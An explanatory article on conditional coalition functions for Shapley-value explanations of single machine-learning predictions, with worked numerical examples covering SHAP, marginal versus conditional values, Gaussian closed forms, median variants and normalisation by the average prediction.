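# Conditional coalition functions for explaining a single prediction

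## Why does explaining one prediction require a value for every subset of features?

A conditional coalition function measures how much a group of a model's inputs accounts for one of the model's predictions. For each group, it gives the model's average output over cases that have the same values for those inputs as the case being explained, usually minus the average output over all cases. Several explanation methods in machine learning require this number for every possible group of inputs, and they combine the numbers into a single score per input. The best-known way to combine them is the Shapley value, from game theory.

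A trained model f takes a list of n features and returns a number. The explained input x is the list of feature values whose prediction f(x) we want to understand. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a passenger of the Titanic. Passengers in the data had a 32% chance of survival overall, and a simple classifier gave this passenger 67%. Being female raised her predicted chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. Such contributions can be read from that classifier's formula after taking logarithms. Most models have no such formula, so a general method can only change the inputs and observe the outputs.

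### Removing one feature at a time

A natural way to measure a feature's contribution is to hide its value and see how much the prediction changes. This works for an additive model, whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, take f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, and explain the prediction at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3. Hiding x₁ replaces the term 2x₁ = 1 with its average, 0, so x₁ contributes 1. By the same reasoning, x₂ contributes −1. The contributions cancel, so the prediction equals the average prediction, 4. Hiding x₁ has the same effect whatever x₂ is, so one test per feature is enough.

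When features interact, the test can fail completely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example is the logical expression (1 OR 1), which is 1 because an OR expression needs only one of its parts to be 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so the test gives both values a contribution of zero and leaves the output unexplained. The same would happen with a diagnostic model that reacts to either of two laboratory tests when a patient is positive on both. Two general explanation methods from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues, had this defect.

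The explanation also requires the expected output when both values are hidden. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the four possible inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) as equally likely. Three of them give 1, so the expected output is 3/4.

| Values known | Expected output | Gain over knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3/4 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1/4 |
| second only | 1 | 1/4 |
| both | 1 | 1/4 |

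Each value contributes 1/4 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, and the one-at-a-time test measures only the second case. To divide the total, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first credit each value with the 1/4 it contributes alone. They then assign −1/4 to the combination, because the pair contributes only 1/4 while the separate credits add up to 1/2, and split that −1/4 equally between the two values. Each value ends up with 1/8, so together they account for the full 1/4.

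Testing pairs as well as single features would work for this example, but not for (1 OR 1 OR 1), where hiding any two values leaves the output at 1. Starting with every value hidden and revealing only one can also fail. "Exclusive or" gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. If all inputs are equally likely, knowing either value alone leaves the chance of a 1 at one half, and only the two together determine the output. A method that has to work for any model cannot rule out any subset in advance, so it needs a value for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. That means 4 values for two features, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Programs for larger problems evaluate a sample of the subsets, but the definition still includes every one.

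### The output for an incomplete input

N is the set of all features. A coalition, a term from game theory, is any subset S of N whose values we treat as known. In the empty coalition ∅, no values are known. A coalition function v assigns a number to every coalition. The literature also calls it a value function, characteristic function or contribution function. The last column of the table above is a coalition function for (1 OR 1).

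The model f accepts only complete inputs. A credit model that reads income, age and existing debt has an output for each full set of three values, but none for "income 40,000, the rest unknown". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say they need a substitute for such an output because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Since f has no output when only the features in S are known, whoever explains the prediction has to define one.

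*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) collected 26 explanation methods that all remove features, but in very different ways. Some replace the missing features with zero or another default value, some blur part of an image, and some train a separate model for each subset. A large group averages the model's output over values that the missing features might have had. The conditional coalition function belongs to this last group and relies on two ideas from probability.

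An expectation is an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a city has four kinds of morning, and a model predicts the length of a bus journey from the weather and the traffic:

| Weather | Traffic | Share of mornings | Predicted journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | light | 0.5 | 20 minutes |
| dry | heavy | 0.2 | 30 minutes |
| rain | light | 0.1 | 25 minutes |
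| rain | heavy | 0.2 | 40 minutes |

The expected journey is 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 26.5 minutes. A conditional expectation is the same kind of average, taken only over the cases that fit what is already known. If it is raining, the two dry rows drop out. The rainy rows make up 0.3 of all mornings, so 1/3 of rainy mornings have light traffic and 2/3 have heavy traffic, and the average is 1/3 × 25 + 2/3 × 40 = 35 minutes. This average is higher both because rain lengthens the predicted journey at either level of traffic and because heavy traffic is more likely on rainy mornings (2/3) than on all mornings (0.4).

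X is a random input from the reference distribution, the population of inputs we average over (here, the city's mornings). The average prediction, E[f(X)], is 26.5. The conditional value of a coalition S is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's expected output given that the features in S have the same values as in x, the input being explained. For a rainy morning with light traffic, the conditional value is 35 for the weather alone and 25, which is the prediction itself, for both features together.

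### Dividing the total among the features

A reader faced with 2ⁿ numbers still lacks an explanation, and this is where the Shapley value comes in. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for a problem that had nothing to do with models. A group of players earns a payoff by cooperating, v(S) is what the members of S could earn on their own, and the players want a fair division of the total. Shapley's answer for player i is

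φᵢ(v) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of members of S, and n is the number of players. The bracket holds what i adds on joining S. The weight has a simple reading: if the players enter a room one by one in random order, w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S are inside when i arrives. The Shapley value is thus a player's average addition over all orders of arrival. In (1 OR 1) there are two orders. The first value adds 1/4 in one of them and 0 in the other, which gives the 1/8 found above by splitting interactions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that the two calculations agree for any number of features.

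What recommends this formula over other averages is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley showed that only one rule of division meets four conditions, which Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state in this form:

- Efficiency: the players' credits add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal credit.
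- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of several others, each player's credit in it is the same weighted sum of that player's credits in the others.

The four axioms refer to the coalition function v, not to the model f. They determine how to divide a given v, but not which v to use. In the expression (1 OR 1), for example, each value gets 1/8 with the expectations used above. If a missing value counts as 0 instead, the empty coalition is worth 0, every other coalition is worth 1, and each value gets 1/2. If a missing value counts as 1, every coalition is worth 1 and both values get 0. All three results satisfy the four axioms for the same model and input.

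Covert and colleagues make the same separation in general terms, treating how a method removes features and how it summarises their influence as independent choices that can be combined in any way. Praise for Shapley values as the uniquely fair attribution therefore applies only to how influence is summarised, and whether the credits mean anything for the prediction depends on v.

### From retraining to conditional expectations

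The first ways of defining v involved training more models. Lipovetsky and Conklin did this for linear regression in 2001, fitting a separate regression to every subset of features. Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, applied the approach to explaining single classifications. Their value for S was the output of a classifier retrained on only the features in S, minus the output of one trained on no features. This gives a value for every coalition, but it requires up to 2ⁿ training runs, and the values come from models other than the one being explained.

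A year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original model and averaged its output over every possible combination of the missing features' values, weighting each combination equally. This avoided retraining, but it meant that a combination nobody has ever observed counts as much as the most common one. Later readers disagreed about what the 2010 method averages over. Lundberg and Lee took it to be the training data, while Merrick and Taly took it to be a uniform distribution. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) also describes it as uniform, and the 2010 definition supports this reading because it explicitly assumes uniformly distributed values.

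The conditional expectation predates Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, where accounts of it often start. In their 2013 article, Štrumbelj and Kononenko subtracted the average prediction from the expected output given the known values. *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, by Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), contains the same expression. In both works, the general algorithm assumes that the features are independent, which makes the averages much easier to sample. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) built on the 2013 method, and their 2017 paper made it famous as SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

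That 2017 paper repeats the earlier pattern by defining SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, then listing feature independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimation method it introduced, relies on this assumption. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr* that the method therefore estimates a different coalition function, the marginal value, computed by drawing the missing features without regard to the known ones. The two functions agree when the features are independent, but they would differ in the bus example because rain and heavy traffic tend to occur together.

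### Current software

In a 2025 survey, Jullum and colleagues found that almost all available libraries computed only the marginal value, including the most popular one, the Python package shap. Their own R package shapr and its Python companion shaprpy concentrate on the conditional value. Another Python library, shapiq, had only a simple conditional method at the time of the survey, but its 2026 documentation lists several, along with a marginal one. For importance measured over a whole dataset rather than one prediction, the package xplainfi provides both versions, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

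Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about which version is standard. Olsen and Christensen say it is the conditional formulation. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the marginal one has displaced it and that the most widely used packages compute it. The second account is better supported as a description of practice, notably by the shapr survey, which Olsen co-authored.

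SHAP's documentation page on tree-based models states that "SHAP values rely on conditional expectations", but if the user supplies a background dataset, the default setting computes the marginal value. If the user supplies none, the program follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. This method aims to estimate the conditional value, but Jullum and colleagues warn that it is often severely biased. Because the two options use different coalition functions, two people can run SHAP on the same model and input and get different credits for the same features if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

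## How is the conditional value of a feature subset built?

Before any subtraction of the average prediction, the conditional value of a coalition S is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat the conditional value of a feature subset as a function of the explained input, the model and the reference distribution.

Computing v(S) takes three steps:

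1. Fix the coalition S and note the values x_S that its features have in the explained input.
2. Keep only the inputs in the reference distribution that have those same values, whatever their other features are, and rescale the probabilities of these inputs so that they add up to 1.
3. Run the model on each remaining input and average the outputs, with the rescaled probabilities as weights.

For discrete features, which take separate values such as 0 and 1, the steps amount to a sum:

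v(S) = Σ f(x_S, z) × P(X_rest = z | X_S = x_S)

Here z runs over every combination of values for the features outside S, and f(x_S, z) is the output when the known features keep their values from x and the others take the values z. The conditional probability is P(X_S = x_S, X_rest = z) divided by P(X_S = x_S), and this division is the rescaling in step 2.

Continuous features, such as a temperature, need an integral instead:

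v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, z) p(z | x_S) dz

The density p gives the probability per unit volume near each point, and p(z | x_S) is the joint density p(x_S, z) divided by p(x_S). We sum over the missing features that are discrete and integrate over those that are continuous.

### An example with four inputs

Take two features that are each 0 or 1 and usually agree:

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
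| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 60 |

The explained input is (1,1), with a prediction of 60. It helps to picture 100 inputs in these proportions.

- With nothing known, all 100 inputs remain. Their outputs add up to 3,300, so v(∅) = 33.
- With x₁ = 1 known, 50 inputs remain. Ten of them give 20 and forty give 60, so v({1}) = 2,600 / 50 = 52.
- With x₂ = 1 known, 50 inputs remain. Ten give 30 and forty give 60, so v({2}) = 2,700 / 50 = 54.
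- With both known, only the forty inputs (1,1) remain, and v({1,2}) = 60.

Knowing that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 19, and only part of that comes from the first feature's own effect. The model's formula is 10 + 10x₁ + 20x₂ + 20x₁x₂. The average of 10x₁ rises from 5 to 10. The probability that x₂ = 1 also rises, from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the average of 20x₂ from 10 to 16. The last term is nonzero only when both features are 1, so its average rises from 8 to 16. The conditional value includes all three changes.

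The same steps give the values for the other possible inputs:

| Explained input | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 33 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| (1,0) | 33 | 52 | 12 | 20 |
| (0,1) | 33 | 14 | 54 | 30 |
| (1,1) | 33 | 52 | 54 | 60 |

The coalition {1} has the value 52 for both (1,0) and (1,1), because v({1}) depends on the explained input only through x₁. This value is far from the prediction of 20 for (1,0), because most inputs with x₁ = 1 also have x₂ = 1.

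A different reference distribution would change the values even with the same model. Suppose the two features always agreed, with (0,0) and (1,1) equally likely, so that knowing one feature meant knowing the other. The average prediction would then be 35, and v({1}) and v({2}) would both be 60 for the input (1,1).

### Why the average?

Step 3 reduces many outputs to one number, and the mean is only one way to do that. The usual justification is that it makes the best guess under squared error. Suppose someone knows x_S, has to guess the model's output for a random input with those values, and pays a penalty equal to the square of the error. For a guess c, the expected penalty is

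E[(f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S] = E[(f(X) − v(S))² | X_S = x_S] + (v(S) − c)²

The formula has no cross term because f(X) − v(S) averages to zero over the remaining inputs. The first term on the right does not depend on the guess c, so the expected penalty is smallest when c = v(S). In the four-row example with x₁ = 1 known, the expected penalty is 256 + (52 − c)², which is 256 for a guess of 52 and 320 for a guess of 60, the most common output.

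Olsen and Christensen also write v(S) as the constant that predicts f(X) with the smallest expected squared error when x_S is fixed, which makes it possible to estimate v(S) by regression. When x_S varies, v(S) is the function of the known features that predicts f(X) with the smallest mean squared error. *Accurate computation of conditional expectation for highly non-linear problems* (2018) gives an equivalent condition called orthogonality, which requires the error f(X) − v(S) to average to zero after multiplication by any function of the known features.

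Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, give three reasons for using the mean: it minimises squared error, it summarises the whole probability distribution, and it is the most common estimator in prediction. The last two are weaker reasons. Every output affects the mean, but very different sets of outputs can have the same mean, and common use is just convention. Aas and colleagues also say that other measures, such as the conditional median, may be appropriate.

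Covert and colleagues have a separate argument from the laws of probability. A classifier's output estimates the probability of an outcome Y given all the features. Its output for a coalition should then estimate the probability of Y given only the features in S, and probability theory connects the two:

P(Y | x_S) = Σ P(Y | x_S, z) × P(z | x_S)

Replacing P(Y | x_S, z) with the model's output gives the formula for v(S). Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of inputs, no other way of handling incomplete inputs obeys these laws. They prove the same for regression models that estimate the mean of Y. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites both this argument and squared error to support its choice.

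The theorem does not determine which distribution to use. Replacing missing features with fixed default values is also consistent with the laws of probability, but for a distribution in which the features always take those values. Covert and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the natural choice. Their result does not cover models that output something other than a probability or a mean, such as a predicted median or a ranking score. The squared-error argument still applies to those models.

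The conditional value v(S) is the model's expected output given x_S, which can differ from the expected real outcome. The two are equal if the outcome Y is f(X) plus zero-mean noise that is independent of the features. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that the features' credits for the model and for the outcome are then the same. If the model has systematic errors, this condition fails, and v(S) includes their average given x_S.

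### Combining models and coalitions

When the reference distribution and the features stay the same, the conditional value is linear in the model. For two models f and g and two constants a and b,

Σ [a f(x_S, z) + b g(x_S, z)] P(z | x_S) = a Σ f(x_S, z) P(z | x_S) + b Σ g(x_S, z) P(z | x_S)

This works because the weights P(z | x_S) do not depend on the model. The integral for continuous features splits in the same way.

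Linearity of v in the model f is useful for models that average smaller ones, such as a random forest, which averages the outputs of decision trees. It makes the forest's value for a coalition the average of the trees' values. Since the Shapley value is linear in v, the forest's credits are then the average of the trees' credits. Shapley's linearity axiom carries over to models this way only if v is linear in f.

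Linearity does not extend to curved transformations of the output. Many classifiers can report either a probability or its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose two equally likely inputs remain after step 2, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The average probability is 0.7, but averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.75. A user therefore has to choose the scale before computing any conditional values. Aas and colleagues point out that sums of credits on the probability scale can fall outside 0 to 1, but that people find contributions to log-odds hard to interpret. They regard the choice as more practical than mathematical.

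Small changes in the model's output also have a limited effect on the conditional values. The mean squared difference between two models' conditional values is never larger than the mean squared difference between their outputs, by the conditional Jensen inequality (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the resulting Shapley values. Two models with the same output on every input that occurs therefore have the same conditional values, even if their formulas differ. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ have the same v(S) for every S.

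An averaging rule, the tower property, also connects the conditional values of different coalitions. *Markov chains revisited* (2020) states it together with linearity. Adding features to a coalition can raise or lower its value, but averaged over the values the added features might take, the new value equals the old one. In the four-row example, knowing x₁ = 1 gives 52. Learning x₂ as well gives 60 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, which still averages to 52.

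### What a median would change

The median, which has half the probability on either side, is the best guess when the penalty is the absolute error rather than the squared error. In *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022) replace the mean with a median in median-SHAP, a method designed for models that predict how long patients will survive. A few very long predicted survival times can pull the mean far above what is typical, and doctors more often report the median.

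Ter-Minassian and colleagues illustrate the effect of outliers with a model whose single feature, x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model outputs −x, minus another 1,000 when x exceeds 0.99. This 1% of inputs moves the average prediction from −0.5 to −10.5. An ordinary input at x = 0.5 has an output of −0.5, which is 10 above the average but equal to the median.

They also want to compare with a real person. A group may have no patient whose predicted survival time equals the mean, but some patient has the median prediction, at least when the number of patients is odd. In one of their datasets, the patient with the median prediction among 500 heart attack patients was a 59-year-old with a heart rate of 117 and a history of heart failure.

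To test the method, Ter-Minassian and colleagues labelled each of these patients by whether the predicted survival time was above the median. They trained a classifier on the labels, explained it with ordinary SHAP, and compared the result with the mean-based and median-based explanations of the original model. For age, the credits differed from the classifier's by an average of 7.84 with the mean and 1.87 with the median. The median also came closer for heart rate and body mass index, but not for heart failure. In a second dataset, on breast cancer, it came closer for three of four features. The test favours the median by design, because the classifier is trained to predict whether a patient's predicted survival time is above the median. The results support the method for that question, but they don't show that medians give better explanations in general.

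If the median replaces the mean, the median for a sum of models can differ from the sum of their medians. Suppose three equally likely inputs remain after step 2. One model gives 0, 0 and 3 for them, and another gives 0, 3 and 0. Both medians are 0, but the sum of the models gives 0, 3 and 3, with a median of 3. As a result, the credits for a forest are no longer the average of its trees' credits.

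The averaging rule also fails for medians. In the four-row example, the median output is 10 when x₁ = 0 and 60 when x₁ = 1. These cases are equally likely, so the two medians average 35. When no features are known, any number from 20 to 30 is a median, because half the probability lies at 20 or below and half at 30 or above. The average of 35 is outside this range.

With 25, the midpoint, as the value for knowing nothing, the explained input (1,1) has these values:

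| Known features | Conditional mean | Conditional median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 25 |
| first only | 52 | 60 |
| second only | 54 | 60 |
| both | 60 | 60 |

The median is unaffected by the 20% chance that the other feature is 0, so either feature alone appears to determine the prediction. Shapley values still divide the full difference between the prediction and the starting value. A practical advantage of the median is that, when it is unique, it gives the same answer on the probability and log-odds scales, because converting between them keeps the outputs in the same order.

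### Linear models with Gaussian features

For most models, v(S) requires the whole distribution of the missing features. A linear model, f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, requires only their averages. By linearity, each missing feature contributes its coefficient times its conditional mean, so

E[f(X) | x_S] = f(E[X | x_S])

where E[X | x_S] keeps the known values and replaces every missing value with its expected value given the known ones. Aas and colleagues derive this formula without assuming any particular distribution. One run of the model then replaces the average over many inputs.

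The conditional means still have to come from somewhere, and a multivariate Gaussian distribution gives them in closed form. This is the bell curve extended to several features. It is determined by the features' means μ and their covariance matrix C, which holds each feature's variance and, for each pair, the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. With C divided into blocks for the known and missing features, the conditional distribution of the missing features is again Gaussian:

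- Conditional mean: E[X_rest | x_S] = μ_rest + C_rest,S C_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)
- Conditional variance: Var[X_rest | x_S] = C_rest,rest − C_rest,S C_S,S⁻¹ C_S,rest

When one feature is known and one is missing, and both have mean 0 and variance 1, the missing feature's conditional mean is the correlation ρ times the known value. Its conditional variance is 1 − ρ², which does not depend on the known value. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and the known value is 1, the conditional mean is 0.5 and the conditional variance is 0.75.

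Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1,1,1), with Gaussian features that have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, each Shapley value is the feature's own term in the model: 1, 2 and 3. Now let features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5, with feature 1 still independent of both:

| Known features | Expected values of (x₁, x₂, x₃) | v(S) |
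|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5, 1) | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0.5, 1) | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| all | (1, 1, 1) | 6 |

Feature 1 adds 1 to every coalition, so its Shapley value is 1. Feature 2 adds 3.5 if it comes before feature 3, because it also raises the expected value of x₃, and 1 if it comes after. The two orders are equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2.25. Feature 3 adds 4 if it comes before feature 2 and 1.5 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 2.75. The total is 6 as before, but 0.25 has moved from feature 3 to feature 2.

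For a general correlation ρ, the Shapley values of features 2 and 3 are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. Both approach 2.5 as the features become identical, consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that correlation splits credit between features. A negative correlation moves the two values apart. It can also make the coalition value of a single feature negative, even if its coefficient is positive. At ρ = −0.8, knowing x₂ = 1 lowers the expected value of x₃ to −0.8, so v({2}) = 2 − 2.4 = −0.4.

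The inverse matrix in the formula for the conditional mean prevents double counting. Suppose all three features have correlations of 0.5 with each other. Knowing x₂ = 1 gives an expected x₁ of 0.5. Learning that x₃ = 1 as well raises it to only 2/3, because x₂ already provides much of the information that x₃ gives about x₁. The weights in this calculation depend on the covariances and the coalition but not on the input being explained, so Chen and colleagues do the slow matrix calculations once and then explain any number of predictions quickly.

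For a nonlinear model, running f on the conditional means can give the wrong answer. Let f = x₃² and let x₂ = 1 be known, with the correlation again 0.5. The conditional mean of x₃ is 0.5, so this method gives 0.25. The correct value is the squared mean plus the conditional variance, 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Lundberg and Lee list a simpler shortcut, which replaces missing features with their overall averages, but it requires independent features as well as a linear model.

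Aas and colleagues also use the generalised hyperbolic distribution, which can be skewed and produce more extreme values than a Gaussian. Its conditional distributions belong to the same family, so they also have exact formulas.

### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

If a feature is continuous, the probability that it has any one exact value, such as a temperature of exactly 20 degrees, is zero. Step 2 then keeps inputs with a total probability of zero, and the rescaling becomes 0 / 0. The density formula avoids this division, but a density can be changed at single points without affecting any probabilities.

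Probability theory deals with the problem by defining the conditional expectation as a single function of X_S, not separately for each value. *Accurate computation of conditional expectation for highly non-linear problems* states that such a function exists and is unique up to differences on a set of probability zero. *Markov chains revisited* adds "a.s.", for "almost surely", to linearity and the tower property for the same reason. The function would still satisfy the definition and have the same mean squared error if its value at exactly 20 degrees were changed to a million.

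This freedom is harmless in an average over many inputs, but an explanation of one prediction uses the function's value at a single point, which the definition alone does not determine. A further assumption is needed, usually continuity. If the conditional expectation has a version that is continuous around x_S, and inputs occur in every neighbourhood of x_S, then there is only one such version. Its value at x_S is the limit of ordinary averages over inputs whose known features lie in a shrinking window around x_S.

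*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* assumes that the features have a continuous density that stays above some positive number on a bounded region. The lower limit keeps the denominator p(x_S) away from zero. Strictly, this assumption excludes Gaussian features, whose density falls towards zero far from the mean, although the paper's simulations use them. The Gaussian formulas don't need this lower limit because the density is positive everywhere.

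If a model's output jumps, as a decision tree's does, the conditional value can depend on how it is calculated, even when the density is smooth. Suppose a tree gives 0 up to 20 degrees and 1 above it. At exactly 20 degrees, the density formula gives 0, while a symmetric window gives about one half, however narrow it is. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) accordingly requires both a smooth model and a regular distribution, such as one with continuous conditional densities, for SHAP to meet the paper's conditions for reliability. It also requires a stable estimation method.

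Even with continuity, the value can depend on how the features express a fact. Let income and spending be independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and let the model's output be spending. One dataset records income minus spending, and another records income divided by spending. For a person whose income equals their spending, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. Expected spending is 1/2 given only that the difference is 0, but 2/3 given only that the ratio is 1.

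Both answers are correct. A small window around a difference of 0 allows the same gap between income and spending at every level of spending, while a small window around a ratio of 1 allows a larger gap for people who spend more, so it includes more of them. Converting a single feature to other units would not cause this problem, because each old value would correspond to exactly one new value.

Continuity does not define the conditional value if x_S lies outside the support, the region where inputs occur. In the four-row model, the two features always agree, so the input (1,0) lies outside the support. Each of its values is common on its own, so v({1}) = 60 and v({2}) = 10, but no input has both values, so the conditional value of the full coalition is undefined. One can run the model on (1,0) and use its output, 20, instead. If the model had a third feature, the coalition {1,2} would still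 match no inputs, and there would be no single output to use without a value for that feature. A Gaussian formula would return a number for such a coalition, but only because it assumes that every combination of values is possible.

Using the training data as the reference distribution avoids the 0 / 0 problem when at least one row matches x_S exactly, but such matches are rare with continuous features. Chen and colleagues note that this distribution often gives plausible inputs a probability of zero, even in large samples. Suppose the explained input is a training row and no other row shares any of its values. Conditioning on any nonempty coalition then leaves only that row, so the coalition's value is f(x). The first feature added therefore receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Because the Shapley value averages over all orders of adding features,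 it divides that difference equally among them, regardless of how the model uses them.

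## What are the empty and full subsets worth, and why subtract the average prediction?

Most conditional values depend on how the features occur together, which someone usually has to estimate from data. Two coalitions escape this difficulty. The empty coalition sets no condition, so every input in the reference distribution remains:

v(∅) = E[f(X)]

The full coalition N fixes every feature at its value in x, so only x itself remains:

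v(N) = f(x)

For the input (1,1) in the four-row example, v(∅) is 33 and v(N) is 60. With training data as the reference distribution, computing v(∅) takes one run of the model per row, and computing v(N) takes a single run. Olsen and Christensen call both "trivial to evaluate" and estimate only the other 2ⁿ − 2 values, or 1,022 for ten features. The marginal value is the same as the conditional value for these two subsets, because whether the missing features depend on the known ones makes no difference when no features are known or none are missing.

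### Measuring from the average prediction

The normalised value of a coalition is its conditional value minus the average prediction:

u(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]

For the input (1,1), this gives:

| Known features | Conditional value | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 0 |
| first only | 52 | 19 |
| second only | 54 | 21 |
| both | 60 | 27 |

A subset's worth is now positive if its known values raise the expected output above the average prediction, and negative if they lower it below that average. Feature 1 adds 19 if it comes first and 27 − 21 = 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 12.5. Feature 2 adds 21 if it comes first and 27 − 19 = 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 14.5. The two Shapley values sum to 27, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the average prediction.

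The same calculation for all four inputs gives:

| Explained input | Prediction minus average | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −23 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| (1,0) | −13 | 13.5 | −26.5 |
| (0,1) | −3 | −21.5 | 18.5 |
| (1,1) | 27 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

The prediction for (0,1) is close to the average only because two large credits nearly cancel. If we weight the rows by their probabilities, every column averages to zero. This holds for any model, because a conditional value averaged over the population equals the average prediction. We therefore cannot tell which features matter most by averaging signed credits over the population.

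### What subtracting a constant changes

Subtracting the average prediction has no effect on the Shapley values. To see why, add any constant c to the value of every coalition, so that v′(S) = v(S) + c. Then

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) = [v(S ∪ {i}) + c] − [v(S) + c] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The Shapley formula uses the coalition function only through these differences, so every feature keeps its credit. Normalisation is the case c = −E[f(X)].

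The constant has to be subtracted from every coalition's value. If a program sets v(∅) to 0 but leaves the other values at 52, 54 and 60, whichever feature comes first receives an extra 33. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so both credits rise by 16.5, to 29 and 31.

One reason to subtract the average prediction is a convention of game theory. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define a game as a function that gives the empty coalition the value 0, so their coalition function subtracts the expected output when no values are known. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) writes the conditional coalition function with the average prediction subtracted. This simplifies the sum rule, because the credits then add up to the value of the full coalition without a further subtraction.

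Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that credits which sum to a difference in prediction are "implicitly normalized" and so easier to compare across inputs and models. Such credits do share a starting point, but their size still depends on the units of the prediction. A model that predicts prices in cents has credits a hundred times as large as the same model in euros.

Methods that use ratios of coalition values do depend on the subtraction. Knowing x₁ = 1 gives 87% of the full coalition's value (52 of 60) on the original scale and 70% (19 of 27) after normalisation. The normalised ratio is more informative, since on the original scale the empty coalition already has 55% of the full value. Multiplicative explanations, the aim of *X-SHAP* (2020), need a nonzero starting value. One could write the prediction of 60 as 33 × 1.58 × 1.15, with one factor for each feature in turn, but after normalisation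 the first factor would be 19 / 0, which is undefined.

A similar problem arises with log-odds, because the result depends on whether we subtract before or after converting. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure how much a part of a credit record changes the log-odds of default. Their coalition function averages the predicted probabilities, converts the average to log-odds, and then subtracts the log-odds of the overall default rate. In one of their illustrations, new information raises an applicant's default probability from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds. Subtracting the probabilities first would leave 10%, whose log-odds are −2.20, and the negative value would wrongly suggest that the information lowered the applicant's risk.

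### The average as a separate term

Other authors leave the coalition values alone and report the average prediction as an extra term, φ₀:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

In the four-row example, 60 = 33 + 12.5 + 14.5. Aas and colleagues call φ₀ the "non-distributed gain", a fixed payoff that doesn't depend on any player's actions. Lundberg and Lee treat it as the constant in a linear model with one binary variable per feature, equal to 1 when the feature is known. When every variable is 1, the linear model must return f(x), a requirement they call local accuracy.

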